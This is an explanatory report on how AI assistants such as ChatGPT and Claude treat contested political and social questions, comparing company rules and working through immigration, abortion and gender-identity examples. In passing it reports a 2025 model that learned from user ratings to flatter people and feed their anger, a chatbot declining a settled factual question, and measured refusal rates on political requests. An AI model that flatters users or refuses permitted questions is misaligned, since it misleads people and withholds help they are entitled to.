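# How AI Assistants Handle Contested Political and Social Questions, and How Users Judge Their Bias

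## How does a company shape what its assistant says about politics?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are programs that answer questions and write text on request. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on how pollsters ask, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), a report from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

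Companies therefore have to decide how their assistants should handle questions about subjects such as abortion or tariffs. A content policy is a rule about what an assistant may, must or should not say about a subject. These rules matter most on contested questions, where informed people disagree because of values, definitions or unsettled evidence. A rule affects answers only once the company builds it into the product, which it can do in several places.

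### The layers behind an answer

An assistant's model first learns from bulk text such as web pages, books and forum threads, which teach it language and most of what it can state as fact. The company selects and filters this text but writes very little of it, so the model also picks up the original writers' leanings. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* finds a left-leaning tilt in mainstream assistants unsurprising given how much they learn from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia. Outsiders can't easily check how much each source contributes, because the leading developers do not publish the mix.

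After this stage, a model does little more than continue text. The next stage, post-training, gives it a manner and a set of values, and trains it to decline some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make higher-rated replies more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the reply is correct, whether it follows the company's written rules and whether users like it.

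The weight a company gives each training signal acts as a policy, but it can't be seen in the published rules. In April 2025 OpenAI made several changes to a model's training, including adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people and fed their anger. OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main signal that kept such behaviour in check. Rewarding a model for pleasing users could plausibly also teach it to agree with their political party, though OpenAI was not writing about politics.

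Ratings can also be based on a written description of character. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company rewards the model for replies that better match traits its staff wrote in advance. One trait is answering so that a reader could not identify the writer as conservative or liberal.

Both methods draw on a behaviour specification, a published document stating how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. These documents usually influence replies indirectly, rather than by the model looking up the relevant clause before it replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is written mainly for people, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude. Anthropic explains that Claude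 uses the text to produce practice conversations and rank possible replies, and that the company can then train later models on that material.

Either way, the assistant's behaviour doesn't fully match what the company intends. OpenAI usually writes its specification to describe how its models should behave now or up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach something nobody intended, and it never covers every situation users will raise. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of what its assistant does.

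The specification also sets an order of authority, with the company's instructions first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Some rules bind everyone lower in that order, while others are defaults, which apply unless a developer or user asks for something else.

A company can change its assistant's behavior more quickly through the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's first message, because rewriting them does not require retraining the model. Anthropic regularly updates Claude's system prompt and has used it to ask for balance on political subjects. The company says this method is not foolproof but has found that it can make a substantial difference.

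Web search gives a company another way to shape answers, because it can adjust how the assistant finds and selects sources without changing the model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) left search out of its bias test because retrieval and source selection are separate systems. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, relies on the search company Perplexity, and Brookings saw significant adjustment in only one area, the short list of outlets that the chatbot cites.

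Finally, the people who use the model also shape its answers. Developers can configure Claude to reflect their own political outlook, within Anthropic's usage policy. An ordinary user can ask for a one-sided essay or save standing instructions. Users can also influence answers without meaning to. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on earlier conversations even if the user never asked it to remember anything, and with memory off a model often still has access to the user's name and approximate location, as CITP Blog points out. As a result, two people who ask the same product the same question may get different answers.

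All this makes the assistant different from the bare model that researchers usually query through an API, a programming interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) lists moderation filters and system-prompt rules among the additions that can greatly change the output, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) is entirely about this difference.

### What a company can change overnight

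The flattery episode of 2025 shows roughly how long different changes to an assistant take. OpenAI concluded by a Sunday that the new model was misbehaving, edited the system prompt late that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. System prompts, filters, search sources and a developer's settings can change within hours. Going back to an old model is also quick because it is already trained. A new version takes longer. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to that model in about a year, each involving new post-training. Changing the bulk text means repeating the longest stage of training.

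How quickly an assistant's answers change can therefore hint at which layer someone changed. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov. Asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. The next day it declined to answer the same question on the grounds that it was political commentary, though it still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation. The Straits Times could not establish whether the administration had changed the settings (*US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). Because the answers changed within a day and only on some subjects, this looks more like a new instruction or filter than retraining, but that is an outsider's guess.

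It is less clear how xAI changed Grok's political answers. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, promised to fix the answer by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Brookings thinks the most likely cause of Grok's political shifts is fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), but an edited prompt seems at least as likely for a change this fast.

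### Four kinds of question

A company might add the rule "be balanced on immigration" to one of these layers, but whether the rule is a good one depends on what the user asks.

Some questions are about settled facts, such as who won the 2020 election. Others are about unsettled facts, where there is an answer but the evidence does not yet establish it. Questions can also be about definitions, meaning what a word covers, or about values, meaning what matters and how much. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Americans rate AI answers, treats whether climate change is occurring as a question of fact and whether one favours a carbon tax as a question of values.

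Real questions tend to be mixtures. "Does immigration raise crime?" sounds like a plain request for a fact, and it contains all four kinds.

The definitions have to come first, because whether immigration raises crime depends on what the terms mean. "Immigration" might mean everyone born abroad, or only people without legal status. In *Immigration and Crime in Comparative Perspective*, Kubrin and Ousey criticize researchers for relying too heavily on binary categories such as foreign-born versus native-born. "Crime" might mean homicide, which countries record in comparable ways, or imprisonment, which also reflects how police and courts treat foreigners. "Raise" might mean that immigrants offend more than natives, or that their arrival increases a place's crime rate. Marie and Pinotti (2024) treat these as separate questions in *Immigration and Crime*.

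The questions of whether immigrants commit more crime than natives and whether immigration raises the crime rate can have different answers. In a hypothetical town where 1% of natives and 2% of immigrants commit a crime each year, increasing the immigrant share from 10% to 11% would raise the overall rate from 1.10% to 1.11%, too small a change to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. If immigrants also displace native offenders, the total may not change at all. To answer fairly, an assistant should tell the user which question it is answering.

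Some of the facts are settled. Census data from 1870 to 2020 show that immigrants to the United States, as a group, have never been more likely to be in prison than people born there, and by 2020 they were 60% less likely, according to *Immigrants and their children assimilate into US society and the US economy*. In most other developed countries, immigrants are more likely to be in prison than natives, partly because they are more often young, male and less educated. Across the countries that Marie and Pinotti compare, the immigrant incarceration rate averages about twice the native rate, and in Greece it is 4.5 times as high. A fair answer should give the figure for the country in question, whichever side it supports, and explain what is known about its causes.

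Immigration's effect on local crime rates is harder to establish, because migrants choose where to live. If they move to prosperous places where crime is already low, a simple comparison between places will make immigration look more harmless than it is. Economists try to correct for this by predicting where newcomers will settle from where earlier migrants of the same nationality settled, and relating crime to the predicted numbers. Marie and Pinotti read the resulting evidence as overwhelmingly showing no increase in crime. Kubrin and Ousey agree for the United States, Canada and Australia but consider the European findings more mixed.

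Less is known about unauthorised immigration. Kubrin, Christopher and colleagues (2026) note in *Does unauthorized immigration drive community crime rates?* that few studies separate immigrants by legal status. Their own study of 11,500 American neighbourhoods found no evidence that growth in the unauthorised population drove up crime, Nautilus reports. An assistant should say which way the evidence points and how much of it there is. Presenting the claims that unauthorised immigration does and doesn't drive up crime as equally supported would be false balance, which means treating two sides as equal when the evidence clearly favours one.

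The factual question of whether immigration raises crime often has a value question behind it: how many people should a country admit, and on what terms? Crime figures can inform that choice but can't settle it. The few studies on the subject find that legal status and work permits sharply reduce the chance that an immigrant will commit a crime. Some readers will take this as a reason to legalise immigrants who are already present, and others as a reason to admit only people who already hold a permit. It is right to ask an assistant for balance on this value question. An assistant that went from "immigration does not raise crime" to "so the limits are unjustified" would be presenting a value judgment as a finding.

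### Why "bias" has no agreed definition

Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and Brookings says much the same about neutrality. Bias means departure from a baseline, but that baseline could be the evidence, public opinion or even-handedness, which means giving opposing requests or viewpoints the same depth, engagement and quality of argument. Stray and colleagues propose another baseline, the reply that wins as much approval as possible, in equal measure, from both sides of an issue.

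Mirroring public opinion and following the research can lead to different answers. In 2019, 42% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that immigrants were making the crime situation worse. An assistant that mirrored public opinion would repeat that view far more often than the research warrants, while one that followed the research would look slanted to many of the 42%. Anyone measuring bias therefore has to pick a baseline first. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares xAI's online encyclopedia with the older one, picks its baseline openly by including a definition modelled on Wikipedia's neutrality principle in the instructions for its AI judges.

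It helps to ask what form the supposed bias takes. There are at least five, and a checker needs something different to catch each.

| Form | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Immigrants in the United States go to prison more often than natives | A reliable source |
| One-sided selection of true statements | Greek prison figures, with no mention of the research on local crime rates | Knowledge of what the reply left out |
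| Loaded word | "Invasion" for a rise in arrivals | A neutral alternative |
| Unequal refusal | An essay for open borders, and a refusal to write one against | Both requests, side by side |
| Expressed opinion | "The country should admit fewer people", offered as the assistant's own view | The reply alone |

Ordinary fact-checking catches only false statements, but OpenAI notes that bias can appear "even when individual facts are correct". The five categories in its test cover opinions, lopsided coverage, refusals, and language that dismisses or inflames the user's view, but not factual error. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses different categories, with a separate flag for replies that treat one position as the only defensible one. Two tests of "bias" can therefore measure different things.

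### Measured and perceived slant

Measured slant is the political tilt that a test finds in a model's outputs under a stated scoring rule. The scorer is often a grader model, a language model that scores another model's outputs against a rubric. Perceived slant is the tilt that readers report seeing.

Tests of bias and users' judgments of bias cannot substitute for each other. A user whose assistant declines to write an essay cannot know whether it would have written the opposite one, so a test may reveal an unequal refusal that users don't notice in daily use. Conversely, some participants in the study by Stray and colleagues objected to a reply because it gave the other side any space at all, which no rubric for balance would count as a fault. Ratings of bias, fairness and approval were also closely correlated in that study, so a reader who calls an answer biased may partly mean that they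 dislike it.

Perceptions of an assistant's bias can also change while the model stays the same. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe, 2026) describes an experiment testing whether claims that an assistant is politically biased make it less persuasive. A company can change its assistant's answers by editing the system prompt, but it has much less control over what politicians and commentators tell people to expect from them.

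## What do the published rules say about contested questions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed rules for political answers, and they agree on the main point, which is that an assistant should state facts plainly, explain the competing views where people disagree about values, and not volunteer its own opinions. They differ on what it should do when a user asks for its opinion or wants something persuasive. Neither company has a reliable way to tell a factual question from a moral one, and much of what an assistant says about abortion or taxes depends on that distinction.

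### How OpenAI sorts questions

OpenAI (2025) put its political rules in a section of the Model Spec called "Seek the truth together". The company reorganised the document a year later, so some of the October 2025 wording and examples may have changed.

The section begins by banning the assistant from ever steering users towards a goal of its own. OpenAI defines steering broadly to include manipulation, hiding relevant facts, stressing some viewpoints while leaving out others, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. OpenAI's reason for the ban is that forming opinions is a core part of a person's autonomy and identity.

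The next rule, "Assume an objective point of view", applies differently to different kinds of question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly say that these are wrong. It should discuss questions of taste casually, and it need not be objective in fiction or roleplay.

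When a topic has several sides, OpenAI wants the assistant to give the strongest arguments for each. The assistant should give each view space according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These two measures can conflict, as public opinion and research do on the link between immigration and crime. OpenAI doesn't specify which should take priority, or whether "acceptance" means acceptance by the public or by specialists. On factual questions, evidence presumably takes priority, given the separate rule about scientific support. Evidence often can't rank moral positions, so acceptance becomes the main guide, and a minority view would get less space than a popular one, whatever its merits.

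OpenAI concedes that the principle may be controversial, since the assistant may stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong. It defends the principle by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

Neutrality also has limits, and the assistant should answer directly when a question has no moral ambiguity and no valid opposing view. OpenAI gives the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Calling this a complex question with many perspectives would break the rule. A more sensitive example, about misgendering someone to stop a nuclear war, illustrates the same rule. Even when it answers directly, the assistant should avoid blanket condemnation and should not try to persuade the user.

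### What the examples add

The general wording would fit many different assistants. OpenAI makes it more specific with short sample exchanges, most of which pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one.

OpenAI wrote an example of a balanced reply to the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should rise. It gives a paragraph to each side and ends by saying that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and values about fairness. The reply would pass most tests of balance, but a critic could still object that it states in its own voice that higher taxes can raise significant revenue and pay for better services, while attributing the claim about lost investment to "opponents". It also offers no evidence on how much investment falls when taxes rise, although that is a factual question and OpenAI's own rule would call for the research.

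OpenAI accepts two different replies to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant says it has no opinion and offers to present several perspectives. In the other, it starts as if to give an opinion, "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic", but only summarises the arguments of supporters and critics and asks what the user thinks. When a user insists that the assistant must pick a side or the user will be punished, the acceptable reply is to flip an imaginary coin.

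The Independence Day example is about tone. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate the holiday, and the reply OpenAI approves begins "Absolutely!" The reply it rejects also allows celebration but urges the user to reflect critically on the nation's history and to amplify underrepresented groups. OpenAI faults that reply for implying that there is a correct way to celebrate. The company has decided that the user wants reassurance and would not welcome a survey of views, which seems right for most people who would ask. But some Americans regard the holiday as contested, and an assistant that followed the example would treat their view as irrelevant unless the user raised it.

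OpenAI's rules also let users ask for a one-sided argument. The assistant should write the case for limiting buildings to three storeys, and if someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," it should try to. It should even argue that Stalin was a good leader, but the acceptable reply first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. The building-height essay has no such disclaimer. OpenAI leaves the model to decide which essays between these two cases need one. This matters a lot for essays on immigration or abortion, because adding a disclaimer to only one side's essay is an obvious form of bias.

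Another rule in the section is titled "No topic is off limits". OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject is itself a kind of agenda because it implicitly endorses the status quo. In its example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the assistant breaks the rule if it refuses to answer or gives a pleasant description of the square's monuments that omits the 1989 massacre. A separate rule on fairness applies similar thinking to group differences. If a user asks for average scores by ethnicity on the SAT, the American college entrance test, the assistant should supply them. The acceptable reply adds a sentence attributing the gaps to a complex mix of factors, including income and access to good schools.

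### Why objectivity is a default

The Model Spec's order of authority has five levels:

- **Root** rules come only from OpenAI's written policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
- **System** rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or types of user.
- **Developer** rules come from the companies and programmers who build on the model.
- **User** rules come from the person typing. OpenAI also places some of its own defaults here, and a user or developer can switch these off with an explicit instruction.
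- **Guidelines** are the weakest defaults, and context alone can displace them. A request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

Objectivity is a user-level default, so a user can turn it off with an instruction such as "answer as a committed socialist". Mentioning a trip to a union meeting is not such an instruction, and a user who does so should get the same answer on taxes as anyone else. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Requiring users to ask for a different factual stance keeps the change visible.

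If OpenAI had made objectivity a fixed, root-level rule, nobody could ask an assistant to write a partisan speech or play a hostile debater for practice. The company reserves fixed rules mainly for preventing serious harm. It also argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. If objectivity were only a guideline, hints could override it, and an assistant that guessed a user's party could start to cater to that party.

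The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, one level weaker than the rule on objectivity. A bank's customer service bot could reasonably decline to discuss Tiananmen Square, even without an explicit instruction to avoid it. This is in slight tension with the ban on agendas, under which refusing to engage is a form of steering.

Developers can override objectivity too, but OpenAI says it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT. The promise applies to the company rather than the model, and outsiders would struggle to check it because the model keeps the text of those messages private by default.

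### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI edits the Model Spec every few months. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified "Seek the truth together" in September 2025, partly in response to public comments. In August 2026 it clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in political questions. For example, "Why do immigrants go to prison so much more than other Americans?" assumes that immigrants are imprisoned at a higher rate, which census data contradict. An assistant that only supplied reasons would endorse the error.

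OpenAI made the larger revision on 29 October 2026, rebuilding the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also dropped most of its style rules and began calling the model "GPT" rather than "the assistant".

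OpenAI's rewritten rulebook seems to keep the same basic approach to politics. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The 2025 text already let users ask for a one-sided essay. If the model may now also take a side when a user asks "What do you think?", that is a real change from the affirmative action example, in which neither acceptable reply took a side.

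In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is essentially the same, and users still need to give an explicit instruction to override a user-level rule. His main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, that is a particular problem for contested questions, where the spec relies heavily on examples to show which answers are acceptable.

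Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes another addition, a section on how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting appropriately to this context without overgeneralising from it. Someone's chat history can easily reveal how they vote. Because the assistant should still depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed, remembering a user's party membership should not change the substance of its answer about taxes, though it might reasonably change which examples it picks.

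### Anthropic's six behaviours and its character traits

In November 2025 Anthropic published a shorter list of what it wants from Claude on political subjects. Claude should:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information
- stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic
- make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it
- represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus
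- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible
- engage respectfully with a range of views, and generally avoid judging or persuading people who haven't asked for it

Under the third item, Claude should be able to pass what Anthropic calls the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in terms that people on that side would recognise and support. This is harder than giving each side a paragraph. An assistant could list the standard arguments against abortion accurately and still fail if opponents of abortion thought the list missed what they care about.

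Anthropic hedges the list with words such as "most", "generally" and "where possible", and doesn't name the viewpoints for which Claude should decline to make the best case. The list covers only Anthropic's own products.

Alongside the list, Anthropic released seven of the character traits it rewards in training. It has trained models on such traits since early 2024 and calls the process experimental. The traits are written in the first person, as if by Claude, and some go further than the list.

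One published rule covers abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration policy and social justice. On these subjects, Claude should provide information or discuss different perspectives without expressing a personal opinion. The stated reason is "I don't think it's my place" to offer one. Another rule requires Claude to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. A third prohibits rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", along with political advertising and propaganda.

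That last trait is hard to reconcile with making the best case for most viewpoints. Persuasive essays are meant to change minds, and Anthropic's own test of even-handedness includes requests for them and counts refusals against a model. The two are compatible if "unduly" refers to deception or mass targeting and not to ordinary argument, but the model has to decide whether it does. The trait presumably allows a student's debate speech and rules out a batch of tailored campaign messages, but an opinion piece that a campaign volunteer plans to publish could be judged either way.

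Under another of Anthropic's traits, it is not Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Claude should present objective data without suggesting that the person needs to change their mindset. OpenAI's 2025 text instead describes an assistant that is not afraid to disagree respectfully with users or challenge their thinking. If a user states a mistaken belief about crime, both companies want the reply to include the correct figure. But a model trained on Anthropic's trait might stop there, while one trained on OpenAI's text might also explain why the figure undercuts the user's argument.

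Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, partly corrects this tendency to hold back. It sets a high standard of honesty and rules out "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate the user. Claude may openly decline to give an opinion, because the user can see what it is doing. The constitution also says Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves and be wary of promoting its own views. Claude talks to so many people that a nudge that would be harmless from one person could shift opinion across a society. The defaults for political topics are much the same as those in the November list, and developers can adjust them.

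Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as a description of good character. He thinks OpenAI's October revision may have widened the gap. The difference is smaller on politics, because Anthropic's six behaviours read very much like rules.

Other developers have published less on the subject. Google's overview of its Gemini app has described a similar default, which is to give several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it wanted Llama to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Despite that aim, Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, of the six models that Anthropic compared on political requests later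 that year, though Anthropic is a competitor and designed the test. Microsoft published its own rulebook for AI in September 2026.

### Abortion under both sets of rules

Abortion is a useful topic for comparison because a single conversation about it can include almost every kind of question. Anthropic mentions abortion directly in its traits. OpenAI's closest example is euthanasia, so the OpenAI column in the table shows how its general rules would apply to abortion.

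| The user asks | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal? | Laws, norms and cultural perspectives, with no stance | Information or several perspectives, with no stance |
| What do you think about it? | Disclaim an opinion, or summarise both cases | Decline, because it is not Claude's place |
| Write the best case for a ban | Write it | Write it, unless it would "unduly" alter views or serve as propaganda |
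| Does abortion cause breast cancer? | The position with the strongest scientific support | An accurate and comprehensive answer |
| Is abortion murder? | Depends on how the model classifies the question | Depends on whether the model sees a consensus |

The two assistants should give nearly the same answer to the first question. Both would withhold a view on the second, but for different reasons. In OpenAI's sample reply, the assistant says it has no opinion on the matter, while under Anthropic's trait it declines to share one out of good manners. Anthropic's version may be safer because declining to share an opinion involves no false statement, whereas a model that claims to have none looks dishonest if a researcher then shows that it consistently favours one side.

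The written rules differ most on requests for persuasive essays. OpenAI permits most persuasion on request, and its firmest limit is on large-scale abuse. Its highest-level principles rule out using its models for targeted or scaled manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes. Anthropic's trait could apply to much smaller cases, such as a single leaflet for a ballot campaign.

Whether abortion is murder is the hardest question in the table because it has at least three readings. Murder is a legal term, so the question has a factual answer in each country. Most people who ask it probably mean it as a moral question, for which OpenAI's rule calls for context without a stance. But it can also be a question about fundamental human rights, where OpenAI wants a clear verdict. Opponents of abortion say that it violates the right to life, and supporters say that banning it violates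 a woman's rights over her own body. Many people on each side consider the matter as clear as slavery. OpenAI offers genocide and slavery as examples of the exception but gives no test for what else qualifies.

Anthropic's wording raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic asks Claude to give several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus" and to avoid strong partisan stances where "reasonable people can disagree". Someone has to decide whose agreement makes a consensus and who counts as reasonable. Opinion on abortion, for example, differs greatly between countries, and Claude has users in many of them.

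Both companies ask for neutral language, but an assistant also has to judge which words are neutral, because "fetus" and "unborn child" each sound loaded to some people. The published rules would permit it to use the medical term, switch to the user's own word, or mention both.

There are good reasons for these gaps. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a legal system, in which a constitution can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the messy ones. It also argues that greater intelligence wouldn't solve the problem, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make. Deciding in advance whether abortion belongs with slavery or with euthanasia would also mean taking a side. But without such a rule, the model classifies the question itself, in a fraction of a second and usually without telling the user.

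### How closely the models follow the text

Both companies admit that their models don't fully follow these rules, and OpenAI repeated the admission in October 2026. OpenAI has also measured how well its models follow the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used AI models to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short rubric. The researchers took the median of five scores and counted only a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied 72% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking did best, at 89%, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 87%. Some of the improvement is due to the researchers judging old models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

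These percentages cover the whole document, from formatting to self-harm, so they don't measure political balance. A model could score 89% overall and still handle abortion badly. The test has fewer than three conversations for each point, and it uses simple everyday requests with no attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, since they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often real users raise such issues.

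## How do assistants handle questions about gender identity?

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither. Transgender (or trans) people have a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Non-binary people don't identify wholly as men or as women, and "cisgender" describes people who aren't trans.

Companies want their assistants to state facts plainly and stay neutral on values. That is hard with gender identity, because even a short question can mix biology, the meaning of a word, medical evidence, law, values and courtesy. Many arguments about gender are disputes about what a word means, and OpenAI's way of sorting questions has no category for these.

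### "Is a trans woman a woman?"

People on both sides mostly agree about the biology, and an assistant can state it as fact. Apart from those with rare intersex conditions, trans women have male bodies at birth. Hormone treatment changes muscle, body fat, breast tissue and hormone levels, and surgery can change more, but no treatment alters chromosomes or enables a trans woman to produce eggs.

The disagreement over whether trans women are women is about whether the word "woman" refers to biological sex. Most dictionaries define a woman as an adult female human, which excludes trans women. In 2022 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense that includes them, covering an adult who lives and identifies as female. People on both sides accept the same measurements of bodies, so measurements can't decide between the definitions. The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell compares trans women to adoptive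 parents, who count as parents for nearly every purpose even though the biology differs. Another philosopher, Kathleen Stock, argues that society needs a word for female people as a class, to track things like health, crime and sport.

Whether a trans woman is legally a woman depends on the country and sometimes on the statute. In Britain, a trans woman with a gender recognition certificate is a woman for purposes such as marriage. But the UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "woman" in the Equality Act means a biological woman, which excludes trans women even if they have a certificate. Argentina has let adults change their legal sex by declaration since 2012.

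Disputes over the definition of "woman" usually involve a practical question, such as who may use a women's changing room or which prison should house a trans woman. People argue about the word because they expect it to settle these questions, but it doesn't have to. Someone could call trans women women and still want separate rules for prisons, or call them male and still want the law to protect them from discrimination.

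Courtesy also matters when a question is about a specific person. A user who wants help writing a birthday message to a trans sister needs the assistant to use the right name and pronouns, not explain the debate over gender identity.

Under the companies' rules, a fair reply would explain that the answer depends on the definition, describe each definition in terms its supporters accept, and add the law of the user's country where relevant. Many trans people would object that this treats their identity as debatable. Gender-critical feminists, who hold that sex can't change and that women's rights depend on recognising this, would object that the reply presents a biological fact as one opinion among several. Both groups could ask for the direct answer that OpenAI requires when there is no valid opposing view, but they would want opposite answers.

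OpenAI also suggests going by how widely people accept each view, which doesn't help much here. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults said that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, and 38% said that gender can differ from sex assigned at birth. Opinion is different in other countries, and a majority can't establish what a word should mean.

### Who should compete in women's sport?

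More of this question can be measured. Male puberty gives elite runners and swimmers an advantage of very roughly 10% over women, and the gap is larger for upper-body strength. Nobody seriously disputes this, so an assistant should say it plainly.

The evidence is less settled on how much of the advantage remains after hormone treatment. In a 2020 study, Timothy Roberts and colleagues examined the fitness records of trans people in the US Air Force. Before treatment, trans women ran a mile and a half 21% faster than other women. After two years of treatment, they were still 12% faster, but their lead in push-ups and sit-ups had disappeared. In a 2024 laboratory study partly funded by the International Olympic Committee, 23 trans women athletes had a stronger grip than 21 other women athletes but did worse on jumping and aerobic capacity relative to body weight. Both samples were small, and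 few participants competed at the top of any sport.

Even less is known from research about trans girls who never went through male puberty. In 2022, World Aquatics closed its women's events to trans women except those who had avoided nearly all of male puberty. In 2023, World Athletics excluded trans women who had been through male puberty, and it later added a genetic test for the women's category. Rules vary by sport and level and have changed quickly, so an assistant should search for the current ones, because an answer based on its training alone could easily be outdated.

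The remaining choice is between values. Fairness and safety for female athletes weigh heavily in an Olympic final, but many people would give inclusion more weight in a class of eight-year-olds.

### Should minors be able to take puberty blockers?

Puberty blockers stop the body from releasing sex hormones, which halts puberty for as long as a young person takes them. Doctors have long given them to children who start puberty far too early. Since the 1990s some clinics have also prescribed them for gender dysphoria, the distress that a mismatch between body and gender identity can cause.

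Reviewers agree more about the strength of the evidence on puberty blockers than the public debate suggests. For the Cass Review, an inquiry that England's health service commissioned from the paediatrician Hilary Cass, researchers at the University of York assessed 50 studies of blockers and rated only one as high quality. They reported in 2024 that the studies supported no conclusions about the effect on gender dysphoria, mental health or cognitive development, and that bone health and height may suffer during treatment. In 2025, a team at McMaster University in Canada also found the effects very uncertain, as did a US Department of Health and Human Services review published that May. The Endocrine Society's 2017 guideline suggests blockers for adolescents who meet its criteria, but the society graded the evidence for this advice as low quality.

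Medical bodies disagree mainly over what doctors should do while the evidence is weak. Cass advised confining puberty blockers to research, and the UK has banned new prescriptions for under-18s with gender dysphoria outside research. Sweden's health authorities reserve them for research and exceptional cases. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health recommends them for eligible adolescents who have started puberty. In 2023, the American Academy of Pediatrics reaffirmed its support for access and commissioned a systematic review. It later said the US health department's review misrepresented the medical consensus.

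Supporters of continuing to prescribe puberty blockers point out that doctors often have to rely on weak evidence, especially when treating children. They add that waiting also has consequences, because puberty permanently changes the body. Sceptics answer that blockers may not be the pause for reflection that clinics described. In an English study of 44 patients, 43 went on to cross-sex hormones, which affect fertility. Supporters can read the same number as a sign that the clinic chose its patients well. The study had no comparison group, so its results can't show which interpretation is right.

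"Low certainty" is a technical grade meaning that the true effect could differ a lot from the estimate, not that the treatment has failed. In August 2025, several of the McMaster researchers said it was wrong to use their reviews to justify banning the care.

An assistant can therefore go wrong in either direction. "Every major medical association supports this" is close to true of American associations, but it omits the European reviews and restrictions. "Studies show that blockers don't work" misrepresents a lack of good evidence as evidence that they fail. OpenAI's instruction to emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support gives limited guidance here, because the two camps disagree about whether clinical guidelines or systematic reviews deserve more weight. A user who asks whether blockers should be legal also needs to know that people who agree on the evidence can still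 disagree about how much risk parents and adolescents should be allowed to accept.

### Words that signal a side

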